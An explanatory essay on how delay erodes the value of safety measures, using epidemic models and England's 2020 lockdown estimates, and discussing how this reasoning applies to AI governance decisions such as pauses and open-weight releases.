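# How Delay Changes the Value of an AI Safety Measure

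## How a measure loses value while it waits

Many dangers grow while people prepare to act against them. An infection spreads from person to person, and a leaked file from computer to computer. A measure that would have contained the problem in the first week may make little difference in the tenth. Epidemiologists have studied this loss of value closely, because outbreaks can grow fast enough to show it within weeks. Since 2020, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used epidemiologists' reasoning to argue about when companies and governments should act on dangerous AI systems. How well that reasoning applies depends on how the danger grows, and dangers grow in several different ways.

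*Intervention delay* is the time between the moment a danger begins to grow and the moment a measure against it takes effect. It consists of the time taken to notice the danger, decide on a response and carry it out. Public health has a well-developed way of measuring such intervals, the 7-1-7 target. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the authorities within one more day, and the authorities should complete seven early response actions within a further seven days. The target has no separate interval for deciding, which falls mostly within the response. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median event took 6 days to detect, less than a day to notify and 8 days to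 respond to, but one event went undetected for 157 days, and only 27% met the whole target. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The countries chose the events themselves, so the 27% is not a general success rate. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from 2024 and 2025, half of which met the whole target.

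Legislation is much slower. In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) counts 1.67 years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the entry into force of the European Union's AI Act in August 2024. The Act as adopted then allowed another two years before most of its rules applied. ChatGPT's release is a debatable starting point, and most AI dangers are similarly hard to date because they have no identifiable first case.

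Intervention delay is different from delaying AI itself. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, as one way to slow the technology, halting whole categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe. A pause, which is a period when no one works on making the most capable models more capable, delays AI. The pause's intervention delay is the time before it begins. If governments need two years to agree on a one-year pause, the intervention delay is two years, regardless of how much the pause then delays AI.

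A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*. A model is *hosted* if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model remotely, which allows the developer to change or withdraw it. A model has *open weights* if the developer publishes them, which allows anyone to copy and run it.

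### Compounding growth

Growth compounds when a larger amount grows faster. Early in an outbreak, for example, two hundred infected people cause about twice as many new infections as one hundred do. An amount growing at a constant continuous rate r multiplies by e^(rt) over a time t, so its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. At 10% a day, it doubles about every seven days. If a measure comes one doubling time late, the problem is twice as large, and if it comes three doubling times late, the problem is eight times as large.

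In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Each generation of infection multiplies the number of new cases by R. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) notes that a measure introduced k generations late therefore has to control an outbreak about R^k times as large. With an R of 3, a delay of four generations means 81 times as many infections.

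Converting generations into days requires the generation interval g, the typical time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* derives the conversion by noting that n days contain n/g generations, so cases multiply by R^(n/g). Setting this equal to e^(rn), the growth over n days at exponential rate r, gives R = e^(rg). *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* states the relation in this form, under the simplifying assumption that every generation interval equals the average.

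The conversion matters because R alone does not show how much an outbreak grows in a week. If two diseases both have an R of 2, but one has a generation interval of five days and the other fifteen, a week's delay multiplies the faster outbreak by 2.6 and the slower one by 1.4. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to speed. The harm from waiting depends on speed. Strength determines how much transmission the measure must prevent: at an R of 2, it must stop more than half of all infections to shrink the outbreak, however early it starts. Contreras and colleagues point out that a measure that leaves R above 1 mainly delays the wave. They add that very strong packages of restrictions are disproportionately hard to achieve because restrictions tend to overlap. For example,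 closing schools already keeps many parents at home, so an order to work from home adds less. Acting early can make such a strong package unnecessary.

A study of China's first COVID-19 outbreak allows a rough check on the arithmetic. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that introducing control measures one week earlier would have averted 57% of confirmed cases, and three weeks earlier 93%. If acting one week earlier leaves 43% of the cases, and each further week has the same proportional effect, acting three weeks earlier should leave 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43, or about 8%, and avert 92%. This is close to the study's 93%, so the simple formula summarises a much more detailed model well. The study's figures are estimates for a hypothetical outbreak, as are the better-known ones for England's first lockdown.

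### A worked example

Suppose a harm is at 1% of its maximum and doubles every week until it reaches that maximum. A measure would stop all further growth on the day it takes effect, but could not undo harm already done.

| Delay in weeks | Harm done (% of ceiling) | Harm prevented (% of ceiling) | Cost of the latest week (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
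| 2 | 4 | 96 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 92 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 68 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 32 |

The share of harm that the measure can't prevent starts at 1% and doubles with each week of delay. The first week adds only one percentage point, and after three weeks the measure could still prevent 92% of the harm, so people living through those weeks would see very little penalty for waiting. The sixth week adds 32 points, and before the seventh is over the measure can no longer prevent any of the harm.

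Early weeks still matter, because losing the first week adds little harm only if the measure then starts. Suppose an authority takes two weeks to notice the harm, two to decide and two to carry the decision out. If it had noticed one week sooner, it would have finished in five weeks instead of six, and the harm would have stopped at 32% instead of 64%. Saving a week at any stage would prevent the same 32 points of harm, because only the total delay enters the formula. This is the practical reason to prepare a response in advance, even when nobody yet knows whether it will be needed.

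Delay affects measures that take hold gradually a little differently. Kim models a law whose coverage rises along an S-shaped curve while AI spreads along another, and adds up the gap between them. Starting the law one year earlier cuts the total gap by 64%, while shortening a two-year rollout to one year cuts it by only 30%. Most of this difference comes from how the model is set up. Starting a year earlier makes the midpoint of the rollout a full year earlier, but shortening the rollout by a year makes it only six months earlier, since the law already has partial coverage along the way. Kim bases the curves on assumptions rather than data about harm and warns against reading the percentages as predictions. The model is more useful as a reminder that a law only partly in force may already do some good.

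### Other shapes of growth

Under steady growth, each week of delay adds the same amount of harm. A harm that also goes from 1% to 64% in six weeks, but in equal steps, rises by 10.5 percentage points a week and reaches about 33% after three weeks, compared with 8% in the compounding case. For the same end point, compounding makes the early weeks of delay less harmful and the late ones far more harmful, which also makes the danger easier to overlook while it is small.

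No real quantity compounds forever. An epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a product runs short of new customers. The usual formula for growth that levels off is the logistic equation, in which the growth rate is proportional both to the amount reached and to the room still left. If the harm in the example followed it, starting from 1% at the same initial rate, it would reach 39% after six weeks, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The seventh week of delay would add 17 points and the tenth only 7. Another week of delay would then add little harm, as it did at the start, but this time because most of the harm had already happened.

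*Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a fuller epidemic model that counts the burden of restrictions as well as the burden of disease. Speed matters most before the first peak of infections. In one scenario, which begins with about one person in ten thousand infected, a seven-day delay causes an extra 0.39% of the population to catch the disease. The total burden rises with longer delays, partly because a late response must be stricter to catch up, but it always stays below that of an uncontrolled epidemic.

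An irreversible step is a single event, such as the publication of a model's weights, after which a measure no longer works. Until then the measure keeps its full value, so a decision made one day before the event is as good as one made a year before. But nobody may know when the event will happen. If it has a 5% chance of happening each month, the measure has a 95% chance of still being useful after one month and a 54% chance after twelve. The first month of waiting lowers that chance by 5 percentage points and the twelfth by fewer than 3, so the early months of delay do the most damage, the reverse of the compounding case. An authority that treats an irreversible step like an epidemic will therefore underestimate the risk of waiting in the early months.

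Finally, a measure can gain value with time, because people learn what works. Suppose that in the worked example a measure chosen at once has a 60% chance of working, each week of study adds ten points until the chance reaches 100%, and a measure that fails prevents nothing. Acting immediately then prevents 59% of the harm on average, compared with 83% after three weeks, 84% after four and 68% after five. Four weeks is therefore the best wait, but acting a week too late reduces the harm prevented by 16 points, while acting a week too soon reduces it by only about one.

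### Measures that last and measures that run out

All of these examples assume a *sustained measure*, one that stays in force until the danger is gone. Many measures are *temporary* and end when money, patience or legal authority runs out, after which the danger may return. *Regional factors determine the feasibility of an elimination strategy* (2026) simulates epidemic controls that start at full strength on a date between day 0 and day 300 and stop when resources are exhausted. In three of the four cases, the share of people infected ranged from 0 to 80% or more depending on the start date. In the fourth, the controls only dampened the epidemic, and infections surged again once they ended. The share infected in that case stayed between 65 and 85% whatever the start date.

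Early action is most valuable when it can end a threat or contain it until something else ends it, as when epidemic controls last until a vaccine arrives. Otherwise, it only postpones some of the harm it seems to prevent, and a temporary measure may do more good if it starts later. This matters for AI because a pause or an export restriction may last only as long as the political agreement behind it.

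### How the comparison entered the AI debate

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, argues that the pandemic offered the same advantages that many people expected to make a slow AI takeoff relatively safe, and that most institutions wasted them. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually. The post uses safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition: world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The expected advantages were that society could learn from earlier AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. In the pandemic, governments failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus with somewhat different properties. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the disease spread in China,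 but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. As late as March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical.

In a later note, Krakovna added cases where governments had the knowledge but still delayed. The United Kingdom put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of "cancelling Christmas", and both it and Canada imposed travel bans over Omicron when the variant was already spreading at home. But Krakovna also thought that governments had on the whole reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions can improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to those they have already faced.

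Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter, raised three objections. COVID-19 had brought many new problems, which Shah did not expect of AI; decision-makers would have more time with AI; and AI problems could be prevented from arising at all, which is hardly possible with pandemics. Shah partly withdrew the first objection after other readers pointed out that institutions had failed at familiar tasks too. The second is weaker than it looked in 2020. Shah had several years in mind for the relevant decisions, and legislation alone can take that long.

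The most important objection is that prevention avoids the problem of delay. If developers find the causes of dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and remove them before building stronger ones, the measure is in place before the danger starts to grow, so it loses no value by waiting. Krakovna answered that pandemics are partly preventable too, through safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals. Contreras and colleagues similarly argue that measures introduced only after an outbreak has been detected come too late by design, and that prevention requires watching for the conditions that produce outbreaks. This narrows the difference between the two fields, but a developer can still decline to release a model, and nobody can make that decision for a virus. The objection holds only as long as every developer able to build the dangerous system takes the precaution.

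*Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (Malcai and Shur-Ofry, 2021) gives a more formal version of the argument, based on law. Under the principle of proportionality, courts weigh a restriction against the harm it is meant to prevent. If they consider only the harm visible today, the principle favours mild measures at first and strict ones later. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argue that this order should be reversed for a danger that compounds, and they call their approach an "inverse proportionality test". Their example is closing Britain's borders. Britain had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. On the first date, a closure combined with contact tracing could have curbed the epidemic. By the last, it would have been just as strict and burdensome but almost pointless, because a few imported cases no longer mattered beside the thousands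 already in the country.

Malcai and Shur-Ofry also doubt that waiting for evidence helps as much as courts suppose. Small differences in an epidemic's early growth lead to very different outcomes, so more data from the early days may not improve the forecast. Data can even mislead. A study of more than 3,000 people training at gyms in Oslo found no infections, and Israel's parliament later heard it as evidence that gyms were safe, although Oslo had almost no new cases during the study. In the learning example, the chance of choosing the right measure may stay at 60% however long one studies, in which case waiting has no benefit to offset the losses from delay.

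Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply this argument to AI. They write that by the time regulators properly understand what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively, so the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Where risks spread quickly, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. They therefore recommend that regulators act on incomplete findings, for instance by tightening safety standards after interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) instead of waiting for the final report.

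The reasoning is sound for dangers that compound, but Kolt and colleagues do not establish which AI dangers do. They mostly document growth in inputs, such as training compute, which rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, compute grows 16- to 25-fold during a two-year delay, but it does not follow that the harm grows by the same factor, or that it grows smoothly at all. They say that the principle "could" apply to AI and leave its use in specific settings to future work. The drawbacks of early action can also compound. A guardrail that engineers can remove next month does little damage if it turns out to be a mistake, but a restriction that keeps a useful technology from developing may do more damage with each year it stays in force.

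## England's first COVID-19 lockdown

The best-known estimate of the harm a week's delay can do comes from England in March 2020, when infections were growing exponentially and the government tightened its response in steps. On 12 March, a week after the first death in England, it told anyone with a fever or a persistent dry cough to isolate. On 16 March it advised people to work from home and keep their distance from others, and asked whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March. On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a mandatory lockdown, which took effect the next day. It shut down much non-essential activity and required people to stay at home.

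### Moving the lockdown in a model

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, built a model of how the virus spread in England. The model divides the population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease and people who are infectious, and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. It also separates people by age, treats care homes as a separate population and follows patients through hospital. They fitted it to each of seven English regions, using data on deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, virus tests and antibody surveys. They then reran the fitted model with an earlier and a later lockdown.

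| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Starting the lockdown a week earlier prevents 23,000 deaths, and starting it a week later adds about 84,000, as expected when a danger compounds. But the two figures imply different growth rates. Moving from the earlier start to the actual one multiplies deaths by 1.9, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.6 days. Delaying another week multiplies them by 2.7, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 4.8 days.

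Part of the explanation is regional. Knock and colleagues estimate that the epidemic in London and the South East began about two weeks before the rest of the country, and that the date of the lockdown mattered more where the epidemic was less established. Delaying it by another week raises deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, which implies doubling times of about 6.3 and 3.9 days, though with very large uncertainty. The virus was probably closer to running short of people to infect in London, where about 22% of the population had caught it by December 2020, compared with less than 8% in the South West. The growth rate of a national total tends to rise when regional epidemics grow at different speeds, because the fastest ones make up more and more of the total.

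Regional differences can't account for the whole gap. Even if every region had grown as slowly as London does in the late scenario, 46% of the deaths would still have occurred with a lockdown one week earlier, compared with 53% in the model. Some deaths must therefore have depended less on the lockdown's date, and deaths in care homes are the most likely candidates. Care homes accounted for 28% of deaths in the first wave, and infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, peaking on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Once the virus was inside a home, staff and residents could not avoid close contact.

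A simple calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose that about 17,000 people would have died whatever the lockdown date, and that the other 31,600 deaths multiply by 3.7 with each week of delay. These assumptions reproduce both of the model's alternative totals almost exactly. Two adjustable numbers can always match two results, so the match is no evidence that the split is right. It does show that locking down a week earlier could have cut deaths by only 47% even though the epidemic was doubling every four days.

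### A simpler estimate

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found a similar speed of growth using a different method. To avoid assumptions about how long people are infectious or how many others they infect, they worked directly with daily confirmed cases, mostly from hospitals, and looked for the two dates at which growth changed most clearly. At first, cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day, doubling every 3.6 days. Once the voluntary measures had taken effect, they multiplied by 1.06 a day, doubling every 12 days. Under lockdown, they multiplied by 0.96 a day, halving every 17 days.

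Arnold and colleagues then moved both changes one week earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times. Confirmed cases up to 1 June fell by 74%, and deaths by about 34,000. Moving the changes another week earlier prevented only 9,000 more deaths, because few deaths remained to prevent.

Starting a week earlier would also have shortened the lockdown. England needed 69 days of full lockdown to bring new cases down to their level on 1 June, and would have needed 35 with the earlier start. Cases rose by 21% a day before the measures and fell by 4% a day under lockdown, so each day of unchecked growth took nearly five days of lockdown to undo, and a week of it took about 33 days. The usual trade-off between saving lives and limiting restrictions therefore does not fit this part of the epidemic well.

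The 34,000 figure is less certain than the 74% because Arnold and colleagues multiplied cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, which assumes that deaths in care homes would have fallen as steeply as deaths elsewhere. They regard their estimate for hospitals alone, about 21,000 fewer deaths, as more reliable. They also cite other models with broadly similar results. Dagpunar estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 72% of deaths in the United Kingdom. Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated 54% for the United States, rising to 89% for acting two weeks earlier.

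Confirmed cases can also mislead, because they rise when laboratories do more tests. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) notes that the country's testing capacity rose from 1,500 a day on 11 March to more than 6,000 on 20 March, which could have considerably inflated the early growth in cases. Deaths are less affected by this problem, and they grew even faster. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimates from registered deaths in England and Wales that the initial growth rate was 0.254 a day, or a doubling every 2.7 days. The rapid early growth was therefore real, although its exact speed is uncertain.

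### The Inquiry's figure

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry into the pandemic, published its report on how the country's four governments made their main decisions. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes their response as "too little, too late". According to the Inquiry, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come one week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave in England alone. The estimate came from Knock and colleagues' model and reached the Inquiry in evidence from Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who co-wrote the study. It quickly became one of the report's headline findings, and The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) listed it among the key numbers.

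GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact. Their criticism of the wording was fair, because the executive summary of the Inquiry's report stated that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths, although the model's range runs from about 10,000 to about 33,000 lives saved. The country's statistics regulator made the same criticism in February 2026. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He added that the main report had used more careful language, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard and did not change.

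The executive summary presents the 23,000 as the effect of moving the mandatory lockdown. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also records Ferguson's confirmation that the modelled scenario moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. Knock and colleagues had not made this explicit. Connah replied that this difference did not alter the Inquiry's position.

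The 23,000 figure is an estimate for an earlier response as a whole, and Arnold and colleagues' growth rates allow a rough check of how much of the benefit would come from an earlier lockdown alone. Their data show growth slowing around 21 March and turning into decline around 4 April. Moving both changes a week earlier cuts cases by about 73%, while moving only the second cuts them by about 38%. On these numbers, roughly half of the benefit is lost if the government asks nothing of the public until 16 March and then goes straight to a compulsory lockdown.

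### What people did without being told

Both studies attribute the fall in transmission to government measures. In Knock and colleagues' model, the trend in the transmission rate can change only on twelve dates, chosen to match official announcements and interventions. Arnold and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly and defend it by arguing that an epidemic rarely slows by itself while most people can still catch the disease. That argument rules out a shortage of people to infect, but not the possibility that people who hear of full hospitals and rising deaths cut down their contacts before anyone tells them to.

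If they did so in March 2020, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than the models suggest. England had recorded very few deaths by 9 March, so people might have been less alarmed than they were a week later and followed advice to avoid one another less carefully. Neither study allows for this.

The objection applies even more strongly to the estimate for a later lockdown. Deaths would have reached 132,800 only if people had carried on much as before through another week in which the death toll was multiplying. Sweden offers a partial test, because it brought in restrictions but never ordered a full lockdown. Wood and colleagues point out that an Imperial College model had projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths there under social distancing without a lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. Sweden can't show what England would have done, but the comparison gives good reason to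 think that models of this type overstate deaths when a government delays or avoids a lockdown.

### Whether infections had already peaked

A stronger version of the objection holds that infections were falling before the lockdown began. Its main proponent is Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh. Deaths on a given day reflect infections from some weeks before, so rising deaths on 23 March do not show that infections were still rising. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) used the known spread of times between infection and death to find the smooth curve of earlier infections that best fit the daily deaths. He estimated that fatal infections were declining before 24 March, with R already below 1, and that the decline in Sweden began only a day or two later.

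*Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) then rebuilt an earlier version of Knock and colleagues' model to find out why it had given the opposite answer, with R well above 1 on the eve of the lockdown. Wood and Wit let the transmission rate vary smoothly instead of changing slope only on the chosen dates. This change alone lowered the estimate of R just before the lockdown to around 1. When they also corrected two of the model's time intervals, one of which had used a four-day median as the mean, estimated R fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. They conclude that the model cannot reliably estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

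Survey evidence supports an early peak. The REACT-2 study tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms had started. Allowing for the average time from infection to symptoms, Wood and Wit find that infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown, which would be 15 March, one day before even the voluntary measures. Some people will have remembered an ordinary winter cough as COVID-19, which would make the peak appear too early. Wood and colleagues accept this but argue that such cases were too few to produce the whole decline. They also applied Wood's method to ten European countries and found only two lockdowns, the first in Belgium and the second in Italy, that coincided with when infections began to fall.

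The hospital data point to a later peak in infections. In Arnold and colleagues' analysis, confirmed cases kept growing until between 3 and 7 April. In Wood and Wit's own figures, the average delay is 5.8 days from infection to symptoms and another 6.5 days to hospital. Subtracting both delays puts the peak of infections between about 22 and 26 March, a range that includes the start of the lockdown. More testing, and infections that patients caught in hospital, would both make this peak look later. Infections therefore seem more likely to have peaked shortly before the lockdown than after it, but the evidence leaves a range of more than a week.

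Wood's analysis contradicts the claim that only a compulsory lockdown could have ended the growth in infections, but delay would still have mattered if infections peaked before the lockdown. Even if voluntary measures and people's own caution ended the growth in the third week of March, the number of infections at the peak depended on how long they had been doubling. If the same change had come a week sooner, with or without a law, the peak would have been about a quarter as high.

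Wood writes that his analysis "in no way suggests" that the lockdown had no effect on transmission, since it can only have lowered R further, and a lower R means a faster decline. The faster decline mattered most for older people. Infections were still rising in care homes while they fell in the wider population, and every infection avoided outside the homes was one fewer that staff could bring in.

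### The second wave

Knock and colleagues counted deaths only up to 1 July 2020, and they warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because people who escape infection in spring can still catch the virus in autumn. In their model, R was about 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November. Without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, R would have been about 1.05, and the epidemic would have continued to grow. With half of that immunity, R would have been only just below 1, so the lockdown would have done little more than hold infections steady. Wood and colleagues see signs of the same trade-off in Portugal and Denmark, where a smaller first wave was followed by a larger second one.

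Some of the 23,000 deaths would therefore have happened in the winter instead, but several things limit how many. By the end of the first wave, doctors had become better at treating the disease and hospitals were under less strain. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died had fallen from 1.00% to 0.79%, so an infection postponed from March to the autumn was about a fifth less likely to kill. Vaccinations began in December 2020, so infections postponed for longer might have been mild or never happened. The government could also have responded to a larger second wave by bringing its autumn measures forward, as Knock and colleagues suggest, though the Inquiry found that it introduced them too late even for the wave that did occur.

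### What an earlier response could have achieved

The case for acting earlier still holds despite these objections, but the case for an earlier *lockdown* is weaker. Judging by both deaths and hospital cases, the epidemic was doubling every three or four days in early March. Whatever ended that growth would have prevented a large share of first-wave deaths if it had come a week sooner. A reasonable central estimate is that moving the whole response a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, provided that the public would have cooperated as readily on 9 March as on 16 March. That number is too high for a compulsory lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it. The 132,800 deaths projected for a later lockdown are the least credible of the three totals.

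The Inquiry found that the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions had come sooner. Despite the dispute between the Inquiry and its statistical critics, Wood's reconstruction, in which infections fell before the lockdown, supports the same conclusion. Mild measures in early March might have done what the government later tried to do with severe ones, and they would have been easier to reverse if they had turned out to be a mistake.

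Knock and colleagues estimated that keeping the restrictions for two more weeks in May would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 for starting one week earlier. Per week, the earlier start would have prevented more than five times as many deaths. By May infections were already low and falling slowly, so an extra week of restrictions had much less growth to prevent.

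## Temporary epidemic measures that start too early or too late

The estimates for England's first lockdown largely leave out what happened after restrictions ended. When a government can keep a measure in place for only a few weeks, the best start date depends partly on what happens after the measure ends.

### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

SIR, the simplest standard model of an epidemic, divides the population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune. Let S and I be the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Each new infection requires contact between an infected person and a susceptible one, so new infections occur at the rate βSI, where β measures how easily such contacts spread the disease. Infected people recover at the rate γI, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. S therefore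 falls at the rate βSI, and I changes at the rate βSI − γI.

While almost everyone is susceptible, one infected person infects β/γ others on average. Epidemiologists call this starting reproduction number R0. As people become immune, the reproduction number falls to R0 × S, and the number of infected people stops growing when S reaches 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 3, this happens once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease. But about 30% of the population are infected at that point, and they go on infecting others. By the end of the epidemic, about 94% have had the disease.

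A temporary measure lowers β for a while, but the people it protects remain susceptible, so infections grow again if S is still above 1/R0 when it ends. Suppose R0 is 3, infections last 14 days on average, and a measure stops all transmission for 28 days, starting when one person in a thousand is infected. Infections fall to about 14% of their earlier level, then take another 14 days to climb back. The epidemic then follows almost the same course as it would have without the measure, and reaches nearly the same peak six weeks later than it would have.

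Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, describe a real example from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many schools closed after their first infection, and almost all of their pupils were still susceptible when the schools reopened. The closures gained time but hardly changed the size of the outbreak that could follow. The summer holidays came when more people had already been infected. In the United Kingdom, the holidays seem to have split the epidemic into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced the total number of infections.

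### The best date for lowering the peak

Hospitals are under most strain when the most people are ill at once. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, therefore asked how a measure of limited length could make the peak as low as possible. They compared three kinds of measure in the SIR model:

- The optimal measure first holds the reproduction number at exactly 1, so that infections stay level while more people become immune, and then stops all transmission.
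- A fixed measure reduces transmission by the same proportion throughout, as a set of distancing rules might.
- Full suppression stops all transmission from the first day to the last.

With an R0 of 3 and infections lasting 14 days, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak if no measure is taken. A 28-day measure started on its best date lowers the peak to under 15% if it is optimal or fixed, and to well under 20% if it is full suppression. The optimal measure lowers the peak only slightly more than the fixed one, and it would require perfect information and daily adjustment of people's behaviour, so it is useful mainly as a benchmark.

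The best date to start depends on how far the epidemic has got. During 28 days of full suppression, 86% of the people infected at the start recover without infecting anyone, and the model's equations show that this lowers the later peak by the same number of people. If x% of the population is infected on the first day, the epidemic peaks at x% that day and again at (30 − 0.86x)% after the measure ends. The higher peak is lowest when the two are equal, at about 16%.

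| Start of 28-day full suppression | Infected on first day (%) | Later peak (%) | Highest peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks early | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| One week early | 8 | 23 | 23 |
| Best date | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One week late | 26 | 8 | 26 |
| Two weeks late | 30 | 4 | 30 |

Starting a week early loses about half of the achievable reduction in the peak, and starting a week late loses about two-thirds. Morris and colleagues say that a week's delay leaves the peak barely lower than with no measure at all. That is a little too strong for this case, but it is accurate for a two-week delay. A week makes such a large difference because the best start date falls while infections are still growing fast, and the infected share doubles in the week before it. The same timing errors lose even more of the reduction when the disease spreads faster.

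Morris and colleagues prove that two equal peaks are a general feature of well-timed measures in this model. A second wave therefore does not prove that a government acted too soon. If there is no second wave, an earlier measure of the same length would have produced a lower peak.

The difference between early and late errors, which they also call striking, is only two or three percentage points in the table. The stronger reason to prefer an early error is that the government can still correct it. When a measure starts late, the highest peak comes on the day it starts, and nothing done afterwards can lower it. With an early start, the highest peak comes weeks after the measure ends, which leaves time to add hospital beds, find treatments or prepare another round of restrictions.

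A weak measure kept throughout the epidemic makes timing less critical. Morris and colleagues consider one that lowers R0 by 25%, from 3 to 2.25. Early infections double every 7.8 days instead of 4.9, so a week's error matters less. By itself, this measure lowers the peak to about 20%, which is worse than a perfectly timed month of full suppression but better than a month that starts a week early or late. If the government uses both measures and starts full suppression a week after the best date for the combination, the peak is about 15%, compared with 26% when full suppression is used alone and starts a week late.

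These calculations assume that the government knows R0 and the number of people infected, but the British government knew neither in March 2020. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* finds that the best settings for a temporary measure often depend heavily on a model's assumptions. Morris and colleagues themselves advise against trying to start a measure on the best date. They recommend acting early and strongly, and slowing the epidemic by whatever means a society can sustain.

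### How the aim changes the date

A measure meant to minimise total infections should start close to the natural peak, later than one meant to lower the peak. The epidemic is then near the herd immunity threshold, and the measure prevents many of the infections that would otherwise occur beyond that point. Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, find that the best start time for this purpose is closely related to the threshold, both in a well-mixed population and in networks where some people have many more contacts than others.

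Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026), in *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, show the trade-off between lowering the peak of an epidemic and reducing total infections. In their main example, R0 is 1.8 and the measure cuts transmission by 30% for four times the average length of an infection. The peak is lowest if the measure starts when 88% of people are still susceptible, and total infections are lowest if it starts at about 70%. The earlier start raises the share of people ever infected from 63% to 66%, but the later start nearly doubles the peak. A government unsure of its priorities would do better to aim for the lower peak in this case, though Rozán and colleagues caution that the balance may change with other parameter values.

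In *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011) simulated an influenza epidemic that starts with one infected person in a population of 58 million, and a 12-week measure that cuts transmission by a third. The best time to start the measure depended on the aim. Starting in week 6 gave the lowest peak, starting in week 7 gave the fewest cases, and doing nothing gave the shortest epidemic.

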